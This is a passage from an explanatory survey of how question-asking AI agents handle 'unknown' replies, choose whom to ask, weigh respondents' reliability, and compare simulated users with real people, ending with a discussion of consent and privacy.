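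An unclear question can also lead an agent to record a false "no". The agent in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) leads patients through yes-no questions about their symptoms. When a patient replied "uh-huh", the agent logged the question as unanswered, which did no harm because it could ask again. But when it asked whether a patient had been drinking more than usual or had recently stopped drinking, it took "or" to mean exactly one of the two and recorded a wrong "No". A question about whether the patient got little or no exercise caused similar trouble, because "No, I don't get much exercise" means yes. Asking about one thing at a time, without a negative, avoids both problems. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tests whether doctor agents can cope with such misunderstandings, using simulated patients who sometimes misread questions with several parts.

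### How “unknown” changes a question's expected gain

Take the eight equally likely people from earlier and a question that splits them 4 to 4. If every player answers correctly, the question gains 1 bit. Now suppose that players say "unknown" with probability u, whomever they have chosen. An "unknown" leaves all eight people equally likely, so the agent gains nothing from it. The rest of the time, the agent gains as much as before:

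EIG with unknown replies = (1 − u) × EIG without them

If half of all players don't know the answer, the even split gains only 0.5 bits. A question that everyone can answer gains 0.81 bits if it splits the eight people 2 to 6, so the agent should ask that question instead. The even split is better only if more than 81% of players can answer it.

This formula applies when "unknown" is equally likely for every candidate, but people often know more about some candidates than others. Suppose four of the eight people are famous and four are obscure, and the agent asks whether the person comes from a capital city. Players know the answer for all four famous people, and it is yes for two of them, but they don't know it for any of the obscure people. An "unknown" then leaves the four obscure people, or 2 bits of uncertainty, while a yes or a no leaves two famous people, or 1 bit. The average remaining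 uncertainty is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, down from 3, so the question gains 1.5 bits, whereas a question with only two possible replies can gain at most 1.

| Question about the eight people | Chance of "unknown" | Entropy of the reply | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits them 4 to 4, everyone can answer | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Splits them 2 to 6, everyone can answer | 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
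| Splits them 4 to 4, half of players don't know | 50% for every person | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Splits the famous four 2 to 2 | 100% for obscure people, 0% for famous ones | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last two rows, the agent expects "unknown" half the time, and "yes" and "no" a quarter of the time each. Uncertainty sampling would therefore rate the two questions equally, although the agent gains three times as much from one as from the other.

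Real cases are less clear-cut. If players say "unknown" 90% of the time about obscure people and 20% of the time about famous ones, that answer raises the chance that the person is obscure from 50% to 82%. If two of the four obscure people also come from capitals, the agent now gains 0.85 bits on average from the question. An "unknown" still helps the agent identify the person, but the agent learns nothing about where any of the obscure people come from.

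For these calculations, the agent needs a separate probability of "unknown" for each candidate. Chen and colleagues' table contains one because it counts "unknown" as a third kind of reply. An agent without such records could ask a language model how a respondent would reply, but the model may predict "unknown" too rarely. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice medical questions, 162 of which had "I don't know or cannot answer" as the right option. Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for at most 8.6%. A hundred of these questions were about an organ that does not exist, and Jev gave a definite answer to 52 of those. Nobody had warned either model that some questions had no answer. Warnings raised the older GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to about half. The models were also answering for themselves, not predicting what a person would know, but researchers who use a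 language model as the respondent should still check that it answers "unknown" as often as people do.

### Learning which questions people can answer

If the agent doesn't know in advance which questions people can answer, it can learn this as it asks. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for an agent that can ask a fixed number of questions and a respondent who may abstain from answering. An abstention still counts toward the limit, and the respondent would abstain again if the agent repeated the question.

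The agent keeps two separate sets of beliefs. One covers what the answers are, and the other covers how likely the respondent is to abstain on each question. On each turn, it does the following:

1. For every question, it calculates r, the chance of an abstention, and p, the chance of each possible answer if the respondent does answer.
2. It asks the question with the highest value of 1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σp², where the sum runs over the possible answers.
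3. If it gets an answer, it updates both sets of beliefs. If it doesn't, it updates only its beliefs about abstaining.

The agent's beliefs are about which kinds of questions get the answer "unknown", so each answer also teaches it about questions it has not asked. After getting "unknown" for an obscure actor's birthplace, it expects "unknown" for other obscure actors too.

The formula in the second step measures how hard the reply is to predict. It gives the chance that two guesses at the reply differ, if the agent makes each guess at random according to its beliefs. Both guesses are "unknown" with probability r², and both are a particular answer with probability (1 − r)²p². The formula subtracts the probabilities of all these matches from 1.

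For a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no, Σp² is 0.5, and the formula gives:

| Chance of an abstention (r) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.63 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 |

The formula peaks where its slope, −2r + 2(1 − r)Σp², is zero, which is at r = Σp² / (1 + Σp²). Here Σp² is 0.5, so r = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. At that point "yes", "no" and "unknown" are equally likely, so the reply is as unpredictable as it can be.

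The method prefers a question that gets an "unknown" a third of the time to one that always gets an answer, because it is designed to learn the respondent's habits of abstaining as well as the facts. It picks the question expected to rule out the most combinations of answers and abstentions, weighted by their probability, and an "unknown" rules out some of them. Knowing the respondent's habits is useful if many questions remain or if the agent will question the same person again. An agent that wants only the facts and has three questions left should not use this method. It gives the same score to a question that always gets an answer and to one that gets an answer a third of the time, although the second supplies a third as much information about the facts.

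Nguyen and colleagues proved that the method scores, on average, more than 63% as high on this objective as the best plan with the same number of questions. They treated "unknown" as one more possible answer and applied Golovin and Krause's theorem about greedy questioning. A second version of the rule has the same guarantee for the worst case instead of the average.

The method did less well in experiments than the guarantee might suggest. The task was to learn to distinguish messages on two topics, such as motorcycles and baseball, by asking a simulated respondent to label up to 300 of them. The researchers compared the method with random querying and with an ordinary agent that ignored possible abstentions. When the respondent skipped messages on unrelated topics, the method did best once those messages made up more than 40% of the collection. When the respondent skipped the easiest messages,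 the method did well if they made up more than 50%. But when the respondent skipped the hardest messages, the method helped only if they made up between 20% and 40%. Outside that range, neither the method nor the ordinary agent did much better than random querying.

People usually don't know an answer because the question is hard, so this last case is the most realistic of the three. The method did very well here when it started with a good estimate of what the respondent would skip. The researchers based that estimate on the respondent's actual behaviour across the whole collection. An agent could only approximate it from earlier sessions with the same person. Keeping the beliefs separate may also be part of the problem. If people skip messages that could belong to either topic, an "unknown" suggests that the message lies near the border between the topics, and the method does not use that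 information.

### When asking again helps

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, showed how an agent can learn from "unknown" answers. They assumed that a respondent who abstains may answer the same question another time. Suppose the agent wants to know how cold it has to be outside before a caretaker turns on the heating, so it asks about particular temperatures. The caretaker is sure about 0°C and 20°C but often says "it depends" near the threshold, where any answers the caretaker does give are also less reliable.

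If the threshold lies between 0°C and 20°C, the agent asks repeatedly about 5°C, 10°C and 15°C. If it gets clearly more answers other than "unknown" about 5°C than about 10°C, whatever those answers are, the threshold must be closer to 10°C than to 5°C, so the agent can rule out everything below 5°C. It can rule out everything above 15°C in the same way. It can also use the content of the answers, ruling out temperatures below 5°C if the caretaker would clearly turn on the heating at 5°C. Each round removes a quarter of the range, and the agent repeats the process on the rest.

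The new method can save many questions. Suppose the chance of getting an answer rises from zero at the threshold in proportion to the distance from it, and the reliability of the answers rises from pure guesswork in the same way. To make its estimate ten times as precise, an earlier method that relied on the answers needs about 1,000 times as many questions, while the new method needs about ten times as many. But if "it depends" is equally common at all temperatures near the threshold, its frequency doesn't help locate the threshold, and the agent has to rely on the unreliable answers.

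These theoretical results assume that each reply is an independent random draw. A caretaker who has just said "it depends" about 10°C will probably say so again a minute later, and will not put up with being asked fifty times. The method makes more sense if the agent can spread the questions over many people or several weeks.

Asking about a different example sometimes helps more than repeating the same question. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who labels web pages as being about basketball or not. The person labels pages easily until one about basketball jerseys appears, and then answers "I don't know". After a few more pages like it, the person suddenly decides how to treat all basketball clothing and labels it easily from then on. An earlier study observed the same behavior in people sorting documents about subjects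 such as cooking and travel.

In the researchers' model, each new page about basketball clothing has a probability β of leading to such a decision. Showing the same page again does not count. If β is 0.1, the person needs to see ten such pages on average, and the number of extra questions grows in proportion to 1/β. The agent can sometimes avoid these extra questions. In one simulation, it had to find a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold was at 0.5. When the respondent was initially unable to answer about values between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent needed many more questions if β was low. When the values the respondent couldn't answer about were between 0.7 and 0.9, β hardly mattered, because the agent could find the threshold without asking about them.

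A second simulation, in which the agent had to learn to recognise 5s among pictures of handwritten digits, gave a similar result. Choosing questions carefully worked no better than random querying when the respondent was slow to make up their mind about 3s, which look like 5s, but it always worked much better when the difficulty was with 1s. So before using questions on examples a respondent finds difficult, an agent should check whether it needs those answers. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing the person a screenful of examples at once, without asking for labels, since people may make up their minds just by looking.

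### Asking for what people can supply

An agent can avoid many unknown answers by asking different questions. Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, found only a weak link between how relevant a question is to a conversation and whether the conversation goes on to answer it. A language model read 60 real conversations and generated 7,124 questions that a listener might have at various points. Annotators rated how relevant each question was and whether the rest of the conversation answered it. More relevant questions were more likely to get an answer, but the correlation was much weaker than an earlier study had found for news articles and talks. Nobody in the conversations heard these questions, so the result does not show how people would have replied, but it suggests that an agent should estimate relevance and answerability separately.

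Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for software. People who report a bug often leave out details that a programmer needs. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports with some information removed, then gave the shortened reports to an AI agent and asked it to fix the bugs. Before the agent started, a separate model could ask the user questions. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the original report. A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

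They then trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask such questions. Its reward had four equal parts: not asking for information already in the report, not reusing stock questions, asking for what the user can supply, and asking for the kinds of information that most affect whether the agent succeeds. A set of questions that failed one part earned nothing for the parts after it. Without this order, a question about something already in the report could earn a reward because the user can easily answer it.

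| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share of questions that were answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

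CLARITI solved 92 of the 250 tasks and GPT-5 solved 89. That difference is too small to mean anything, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Its questions were no more likely to be answerable, but more of them were about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong (26%, compared with 10% of GPT-5's). The researchers had found this to be the most useful kind of information.

Without the answerability reward, CLARITI solved 31 fewer tasks and did barely better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text. But the share of answerable questions fell by only three percentage points, to about the level of GPT-5 nano, which asked twice as many questions and solved 13 more tasks than CLARITI did without the reward, so something else probably changed as well. The result supports including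 answerability in the reward but does not show how much harm each unanswerable question does.

Another reason for caution is that the simulated user could answer only from the original report, while a real user can look up a version number or run a command. The paper's text and table also give different figures for how often each kind of information is missing from bug reports, so those frequencies, which did not affect the reward, are best ignored.

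The researchers also compared the wording of answerable and unanswerable questions. The differences were modest but pointed the same way for both models they examined, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. Users could more often answer questions about things they could see, copy or try:

| Hard for a user to answer | Easier to answer |
|---|---|
| In what order does the program's middleware run? | Can you share the error trace? |
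| What is the best version to use? | Which version of Python do you have? |
| What is your whole system like? | Can you write ten lines of code that show the problem? |
| What would happen if you restructured the code? | What do you see when you run this test? |

The easier questions ask for different information, from which the agent can work out part of what it needs. The agent can also ask the caretaker who doesn't know when the school got its boiler, "Was this boiler here when you started?" If the caretaker started in 2015 and says yes, the agent can record that the boiler dates from 2015 or earlier.

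An imperfect substitute can still be worth asking. If everyone can answer it and its answer matches the original question's 90% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits, the same as the earlier even split with 10% wrong answers. The original question gains only 0.5 bits if half the players don't know the answer. The agent should store the reply under the question it actually asked. If it stores the reply as an answer to the original question, one entry in ten will be wrong, and nothing will mark the entries as inferred.

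### When to give up on a question

An agent that keeps hearing "unknown" has to decide whether it has asked the wrong people or whether nobody knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody knows when the school got its boiler, and that otherwise each person the agent asks has a 40% chance of knowing. The first person has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of knowing. Each "unknown" makes it more likely that nobody knows, so the chance that the next person will know falls to 15% after one, 11% after two and 7% after three.

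If an answer is worth 10 points and each question deducts 1 point, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer is above 10%. The agent should ask up to three people and then stop. It does not need to plan further ahead, because the chance only falls. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler form of this rule, in which the agent stops after too many "unknown" replies and the limit is the same for every entry. The calculation gives a higher limit for facts that matter more or that people are more likely to know. It assumes that the people asked don't share gaps in their knowledge, and it should exclude replies from people who misunderstood the question.

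An instruction alone does not reliably stop a language model from repeating questions. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave their doctor agents this instruction in *MediQ*, but the agents often repeated questions anyway, especially when the patient's record did not contain the answer. With GPT-3.5 as the doctor, deleting the unanswerable questions from the conversation before the final diagnosis raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Deleting the repeated questions had the same effect, and deleting both was no better than deleting either alone, probably because they were largely the same questions.

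Turning the conversation into a paragraph helped more. Each unanswered question became a plain statement (for example, that the patient's vaccine record was unavailable), so the agent could see what information was missing without reading through its failed attempts to find it. Together with removing repeats, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Sanghvi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy also rose, by about two points, when a separate program summarised the conversation before each diagnosis.

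More recent doctor agents still ask many questions that their simulated patients cannot answer. Meng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMed-LT*, compared eight systems on three sets of cases. Even with the best system, the simulated patient could answer only 60% to 63% of the questions. When it could not answer, it asked the doctor agent not to repeat the question. A real patient could answer many more, because the simulated patients have only a short case description to draw on. Sanghvi and colleagues make the same point about their own simulated patient, since real people rarely say "I don't know" repeatedly.

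Their study also shows that fewer unknown answers do not always mean better questions. Adding a component that listed missing information to the basic agent led to far fewer "I don't know" replies, but it also lowered the accuracy of the diagnoses from 52.8% to 50.6%. The researchers think the agent started asking for details that would confirm its leading diagnosis. A patient can answer such questions easily, but they don't help if the diagnosis is wrong. The component did help when the agent also had programs that suggested other diagnoses.

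Once an agent stops asking, it can answer with what it has, hand the case to a person or admit that it cannot answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how well three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more item of evidence and deferring to a clinician. The models saw the evidence from 50 simulated medical cases a quarter at a time and chose at each stage. By the last stage they had all the evidence, but they were not told so. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT 5.6 Terra in 2%. Asking at that point may be reasonable, since a real doctor could order another test. But a model that asks in half of cases after seeing all the evidence needs an external limit, such as a maximum number of questions or a block on requests that have already failed.

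Training can also teach a model to recognise gaps that no user can fill. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The answer depends on how long they have worked for their employer, which they can say, so the system should ask. If the system's documents don't cover redundancy pay, no reply from the user would help, and it should say that it cannot answer. Systems that relied on better document search and prompting recognised fewer than 14% of these unanswerable cases. A small language model recognised 58% after training on examples of answering, asking and declining. In the other 42%, a person would get either a pointless question or an unsupported answer.

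## Whom to ask, and how far to trust the answers

Whether a question is worth asking depends on who is asked. A school's caretaker might know when the boiler arrived, but the business manager, who keeps the invoices, is more likely to know. An agent therefore has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, and then decide how much to trust the answer.

### Choosing the person along with the question

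Suppose learning the boiler's year is worth 10 points to the agent. The caretaker has a 40% chance of knowing it, and the agent loses 1 point for asking. The manager has an 80% chance but is busy, so the agent loses 4 points for asking. If the agent can ask only one of them, it should ask the manager, because the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 points, compared with 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 for the caretaker.

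If the agent can ask both in turn, it should start with the caretaker. It then expects 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4 points, because it disturbs the manager only when the caretaker doesn't know. Starting with the manager gives 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. As long as one person's not knowing doesn't change the chance that another knows, the agent should ask people in order of their chance of answering divided by the points lost by asking them, highest first.

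### Asking a few people about a whole group

A pollster wants to know what everyone in a group thinks but can question only some of them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, call this problem adaptive group elicitation. In each round, their agent does the following:

1. It scores the possible questions by expected information gain. A language model, trained on earlier survey answers, predicts how each person would reply and how much that reply would reduce the uncertainty about their answers to a set of target questions. The agent adds up these reductions over the whole group and picks the question with the highest total.
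2. It picks the people to ask. A graph network, which is a neural network that works on points and links, connects each person to their demographic groups and to the answers they have given. It describes each person by a list of numbers, and people who tend to answer alike get similar lists. If the agent can afford 50 interviews, it sorts the group into 50 clusters and asks the person at the centre of each.
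3. It adds the replies to the graph, and the network predicts what everyone else would have said. The agent treats these predictions as answers when it chooses the next question.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three American surveys. The largest was the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, from which they took 3,326 people and 30 support-or-oppose questions about policy. The others covered social and political opinions and economic preferences. The researchers trained the agent on people from the South and tested it on people from the West. It put one question per round to 10%, 30% or 50% of the group, and then predicted everyone's answers to five questions it never asked.

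With 10% of people answering in the election survey, its accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than that of the best alternative after one round, and 12.6% higher after four. None of the alternatives had a graph network. Further tests suggest that most of the gain came from filling in the absent replies and not from choosing whom to ask. These are the accuracies for the election survey after four rounds:

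| People asked per round | How the agent chose them | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy for the 5% who most needed asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| 30% | At random | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 30% | By cluster | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| 50% | At random | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| 50% | By cluster | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| All | – | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Choosing people by cluster added less than one percentage point overall, but 7 to 11 points for people whose opinions the network could not predict from those of others. The researchers selected this 5% by how much each person's own answers improved the predictions, so the selection method partly explains a steep rise down the last column. The advantage over random choice is better evidence than that rise, and it also appeared in the social and political survey.

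The researchers also prove that if answers have diminishing returns, an agent that greedily chooses the question and the people together gets at least 43% of the information that the best plan would. Their own agent first picks the question as if everyone would answer it, then picks the people. This method has a weaker guarantee, which also requires that a question suited to the whole group works reasonably well when only a few people answer it.

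The tests replayed stored answers and left out anyone with missing ones, so nobody refused a question or dropped out. In a real survey, the person at the centre of a cluster may not reply, so the agent would need to estimate who is likely to abstain, as in the models from the previous section.

A pollster can also vary the number of people per question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers a firm that has a language model's predictions for every question and can collect a fixed number of human answers. The model might predict fairly well who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte, but predict nearly the same answer for everyone on whether to ban gas stoves. The firm should then ask more people about stoves. But before the survey starts, it has no human answers to show which questions the model predicts poorly.

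### Finding out who knows

In a company, the agent may not know who has the information. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) reports 864 simulations of this problem. The agent had to describe a data table, including what each column meant, by talking to employees. At first, one employee knew everything. The facts then spread from colleague to colleague, but less readily over time, so most employees ended up knowing some columns or none.

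The agent had the organisation chart but didn't know which employees talked to each other informally. It started with a randomly chosen junior employee, to avoid bothering managers. After each reply, it rewrote its description, scored it from 0 to 10, listed the gaps and decided whether to continue with the same person. If an employee named someone who might know more, the agent put that person at the top of its list.

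The final description mentioned every column in 820 of the 864 simulations (94.9%). This is a weak test, because a description can mention a column and explain it badly. Another language model rated the descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence.

The referrals seem more promising. In companies with 200 employees, the agent reached the person who knew everything only 14% of the time, but across all the simulations, reaching that person made almost no difference to how faithful the description was. The agent could piece the facts together from people who each knew a few. This took an average of 36 contacts in the largest companies and 9 in companies of 20, counting repeat visits. Informal ties reduced the number of contacts from 36 in companies with none to 15 in those with the most.

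GPT-4o mini simulated every employee, and the facts never became garbled as they spread. Real employees forget, guess and pass on mistakes, and some would object to a program that keeps sending colleagues to them. Zuin and colleagues mention a trial with staff at Kunumi, the company where they work, but give no numbers from it.

Agents often contact people they don't need. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, using 500 questions in simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people. The agent could search a directory, but its descriptions of what each person knew were vague or mistaken. Some people could only say who else had the information, and 9% of the questions had no answer anywhere in the organisation. An agent based on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, reached 89% of the people it needed, but it didn't need about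 39% of the people it contacted. Despite reaching most of the right people, it scored only 55 out of 100 for correct answers.

An agent can also judge what people know from the way they talk. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot, with 41 testers, of a program that interviewed employees about their use of language models at work. The program rated each person at one of four levels, from novice to expert, and updated the rating after every reply. It asked novices about the benefits and drawbacks of AI tools in their daily work, and asked experts how a public language model could put their organisation's data at risk and what they would do about it.

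*Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version, which judges a person's expertise by how they use specialist terms, whether their factual statements are correct, how deeply they reason, and whether they can apply what they know. Among 246 participants, the level it assigned matched a separate report of the person's expertise in 78.9% of cases. This is useful for pitching a question at the right level, but it is weaker support for believing the answer, since an expert in heating systems may still be wrong about when a particular boiler arrived.

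### Two kinds of doubt about an average

Suppose ten people answer a yes-no question and split 6 to 4, while a hundred people answer another and split 60 to 40. The averages are nearly the same, but the agent should trust the second more. If it starts with one made-up "yes" and one made-up "no", its uncertainty about the true share of "yes" answers is

√(m(1 − m) / (n + 1))

where m is the share of "yes" and n is the number of replies, both counting the made-up ones. This gives about 0.14 for the ten people and 0.05 for the hundred. With 10,000 people, it would fall to 0.005.

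Collecting more answers won't resolve a disagreement like the one among players over whether a character was handsome. The agent should stop asking once it is certain enough about what share of people would give each answer, and then work out what the disagreement means. On a matter of opinion, it should record the split, such as 60–40. But if the question is whether a school has a gas boiler, some respondents must be wrong, and the agent needs to know which.

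### Estimating who is reliable

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. It estimates the right answers and each respondent's reliability together, without a list of correct answers to check against:

1. Assume for now that the majority is right about every question.
2. Estimate how often each respondent gives each reply when the right answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
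3. Use Bayes' rule and these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to every question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each say whether 100 schools have gas boilers, about half of the schools do, and each person is as reliable about a yes as about a no. The method gives these results:

| Who agrees | Number of schools | Chance that Ann is right |
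|---|---|---|
| All three | 45 | 98% |
| Ann and Ben, against Cal | 21 | 90% |
| Ann and Cal, against Ben | 21 | 90% |
| Ben and Cal, against Ann | 13 | 62% |

Ann sides with the majority on 87 schools, and Ben and Cal on 79 each. These counts give their first ratings. As the steps repeat, the ratings settle at 90% for Ann and 70% each for Ben and Cal. For the 13 schools where Ann is alone, the method compares the chance that Ann is right and the other two are wrong, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, with the chance of the reverse, 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Ann's answer therefore has a 62% probability of being right, even though Ben and Cal both disagree with it.

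The ratings come from how often each pair agrees. Ann agrees with each of the others on 66 schools, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 58. Someone who is right 90% of the time and someone who is right 70% of the time should agree in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. Two people who are each right 70% of the time should agree in 58%.

### When majority voting fails

Voting works well when respondents are about equally reliable, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. In the example, voting would get about 87 schools right and the Dawid–Skene method 90, a gain that hardly justifies the extra work. The gap between the two grows when reliability varies more. If Ann were right 95% of the time and the other two flipped coins, the majority would be right only 72.5% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method could not help in that case, because no two people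 would agree more often than chance, so the agent could not tell that Ann was more reliable. It would need at least one more person who knew something about boilers.

Voting also fails when people lean towards one answer. Someone who says yes to everything is always right about schools with gas boilers and always wrong about the rest. The method tracks each person's accuracy separately for the two cases, so it gives this person's replies no weight.

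Neither approach can correct a mistake that most people share. If Ben and Cal both rely on the same outdated website, they will often agree, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. Language models may make shared mistakes more common, since some people now use them to answer surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged respondents who pasted in text or admitted using a language model. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. A few questions with known answers can therefore still expose careless respondents, and they give the agent some evidence of reliability that does not depend on agreement.

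The method needs a record of how each respondent answered many questions that other people also answered. The table that Chen and colleagues built for their guessing game adds up the replies to each question, so careful and careless players count equally. An agent that may need to reweigh its evidence later should store who gave each reply.

### Programs that stand in for people

Most of the agents described so far put their questions to simulated respondents, which are cheap and can be questioned indefinitely. Many of these respondents are given the correct answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o receives the right reply in advance and returns it whenever the agent's question matches the expected one. Unlike a person, such a respondent can't misremember the answer, guess at it or fail to know it, and it rarely misunderstands a badly worded question.

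*InteractComp* (2025) checked its simulated respondent, GPT-4o, against two human annotators on 100 questions, with "I don't know" as one of the possible answers. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.76 and 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators answered from the same hidden text as GPT-4o, so the check shows that GPT-4o reads a text much as people do, not how often people without the text would know the answer.

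The largest comparison of simulated customers with real people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. The models tended to volunteer details that real customers left out, and they rarely lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

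The programs also didn't match how often people express uncertainty. People did so in 7.3% of their messages, GPT-4o in 14.6%, and UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, in 3.0%. UserLM-8b used words of certainty about ten times as often as people did. An agent that learned from such a respondent how much to trust a confident tone would misjudge confident answers from people.

Real people also let an agent's mistakes pass. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how real and simulated users replied when a chatbot challenged something they had said. The simulated user, based on a GPT model, disputed the challenge 21% of the time when the chatbot was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users did so 19% and 24% of the time. If an agent checks a guess by asking "So the boiler is from 2015?", a simulated respondent may therefore be much more likely than a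 real caretaker to correct a mistake. However, three other simulators came close to real people on a related measure, whether users object more to a challenge than to agreement.

Simulated respondents are often too similar for their answers to be worth combining. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that a person's survey answer is partly a random draw from whatever considerations come to mind, while GPT-3.5 gave nearly identical answers to some questions every time. A hundred such answers contain little more information than one, but the formula for uncertainty would count them as answers from a hundred separate people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that, for most of the language models tested, statistical models built on simulated survey answers could not predict real people's results.

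However, in *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared simulated programmers' conversations with real ones and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, not reliably different from guessing. But a respondent can sound human and still know too much or give in too easily. Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable models were not consistently better at imitating users. When they told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its behavior became more humanlike and some less, and its overall score fell.

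Simulated respondents are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for the broad comparison, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Using a different language model as the respondent, as BED-LLM's developers did, removes one source of inflated results but doesn't test how the agent handles human ignorance or fatigue.

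### How many questions people will answer

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured people's patience with questions. They showed 76 people a picture and asked them to describe it so that an AI system could recreate it. An assistant could then ask each person up to 15 questions, and the person could stop at any time. Over 456 rounds, people answered a median of three questions, although they earned $12 an hour and could win a bonus for good results.

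People stopped sooner when the questions were better. In half the rounds, people used an assistant that the researchers had trained with simulated users to ask for the most useful missing details. They answered 2.8 of its questions on average, compared with 4.9 from the untrained version, and the final descriptions and pictures were closer to the originals. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer replies, but the average round took 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of effort.

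The result also shows that training with simulated respondents can carry over to people, even when the simulation misrepresents their patience. Some simulated users answered every question. The impatient ones stopped after a number of questions drawn in advance, regardless of how good the questions were. The researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough. Training with the impatient users brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient simulated users.

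People may not mind questions that help them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied with the assistant, and found judging its responses no more demanding. But they were seeking help for themselves. A caretaker who answers questions for somebody else's knowledge base gets nothing in return, so three questions may be too many.

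### Consent

Chen and colleagues write that players contribute what they know "unknowingly" while they enjoy a game. This does little harm when the question is whether a film star is a singer. But the same design could collect facts about a player's neighbours or employer, and players who don't know that the game stores their answers can't decide to withhold them. Before the game, the agent could tell players that it keeps their answers and why, without revealing which questions it asks to fill the table. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such a notice would put players off.

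Conversation makes the problem worse because people disclose more about themselves to conversational programs than in ordinary questionnaires, according to earlier studies cited by Adeseye and colleagues. Their AI interviewer runs on the researchers' own computers, which keeps the raw answers away from outside companies but doesn't stop the interviewer from collecting more than it needs. An agent that follows referrals through a company also learns who talks to whom and who doesn't know their job. Employees may not want their employer to see this information.

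An agent's knowledge base can include people who never answered a question. Ding and colleagues' agent used details such as age, religion and political party to predict the policy opinions of people it had not questioned, with 76% accuracy. If someone refused to take part in such a survey, the agent would still have their predicted opinions on file unless it deleted them.

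## Open-ended interviews, where no list of questions exists

An agent can calculate a question's expected information gain only if it can list what might be true and estimate how likely each reply is, which it often can't do in an interview. Suppose an agent asks a school's caretaker when the boiler arrived, and the caretaker mentions that one radiator valve has to stay open every January because the pipes once froze. The agent had no hypothesis about valves, so its calculations would not have led it to ask about them.

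Adding "something else" to the list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem. The agent can give it a probability of, say, 20%, but it also needs to know how the caretaker would reply if the truth were something the agent has never thought of.

### Whether equal information has equal worth

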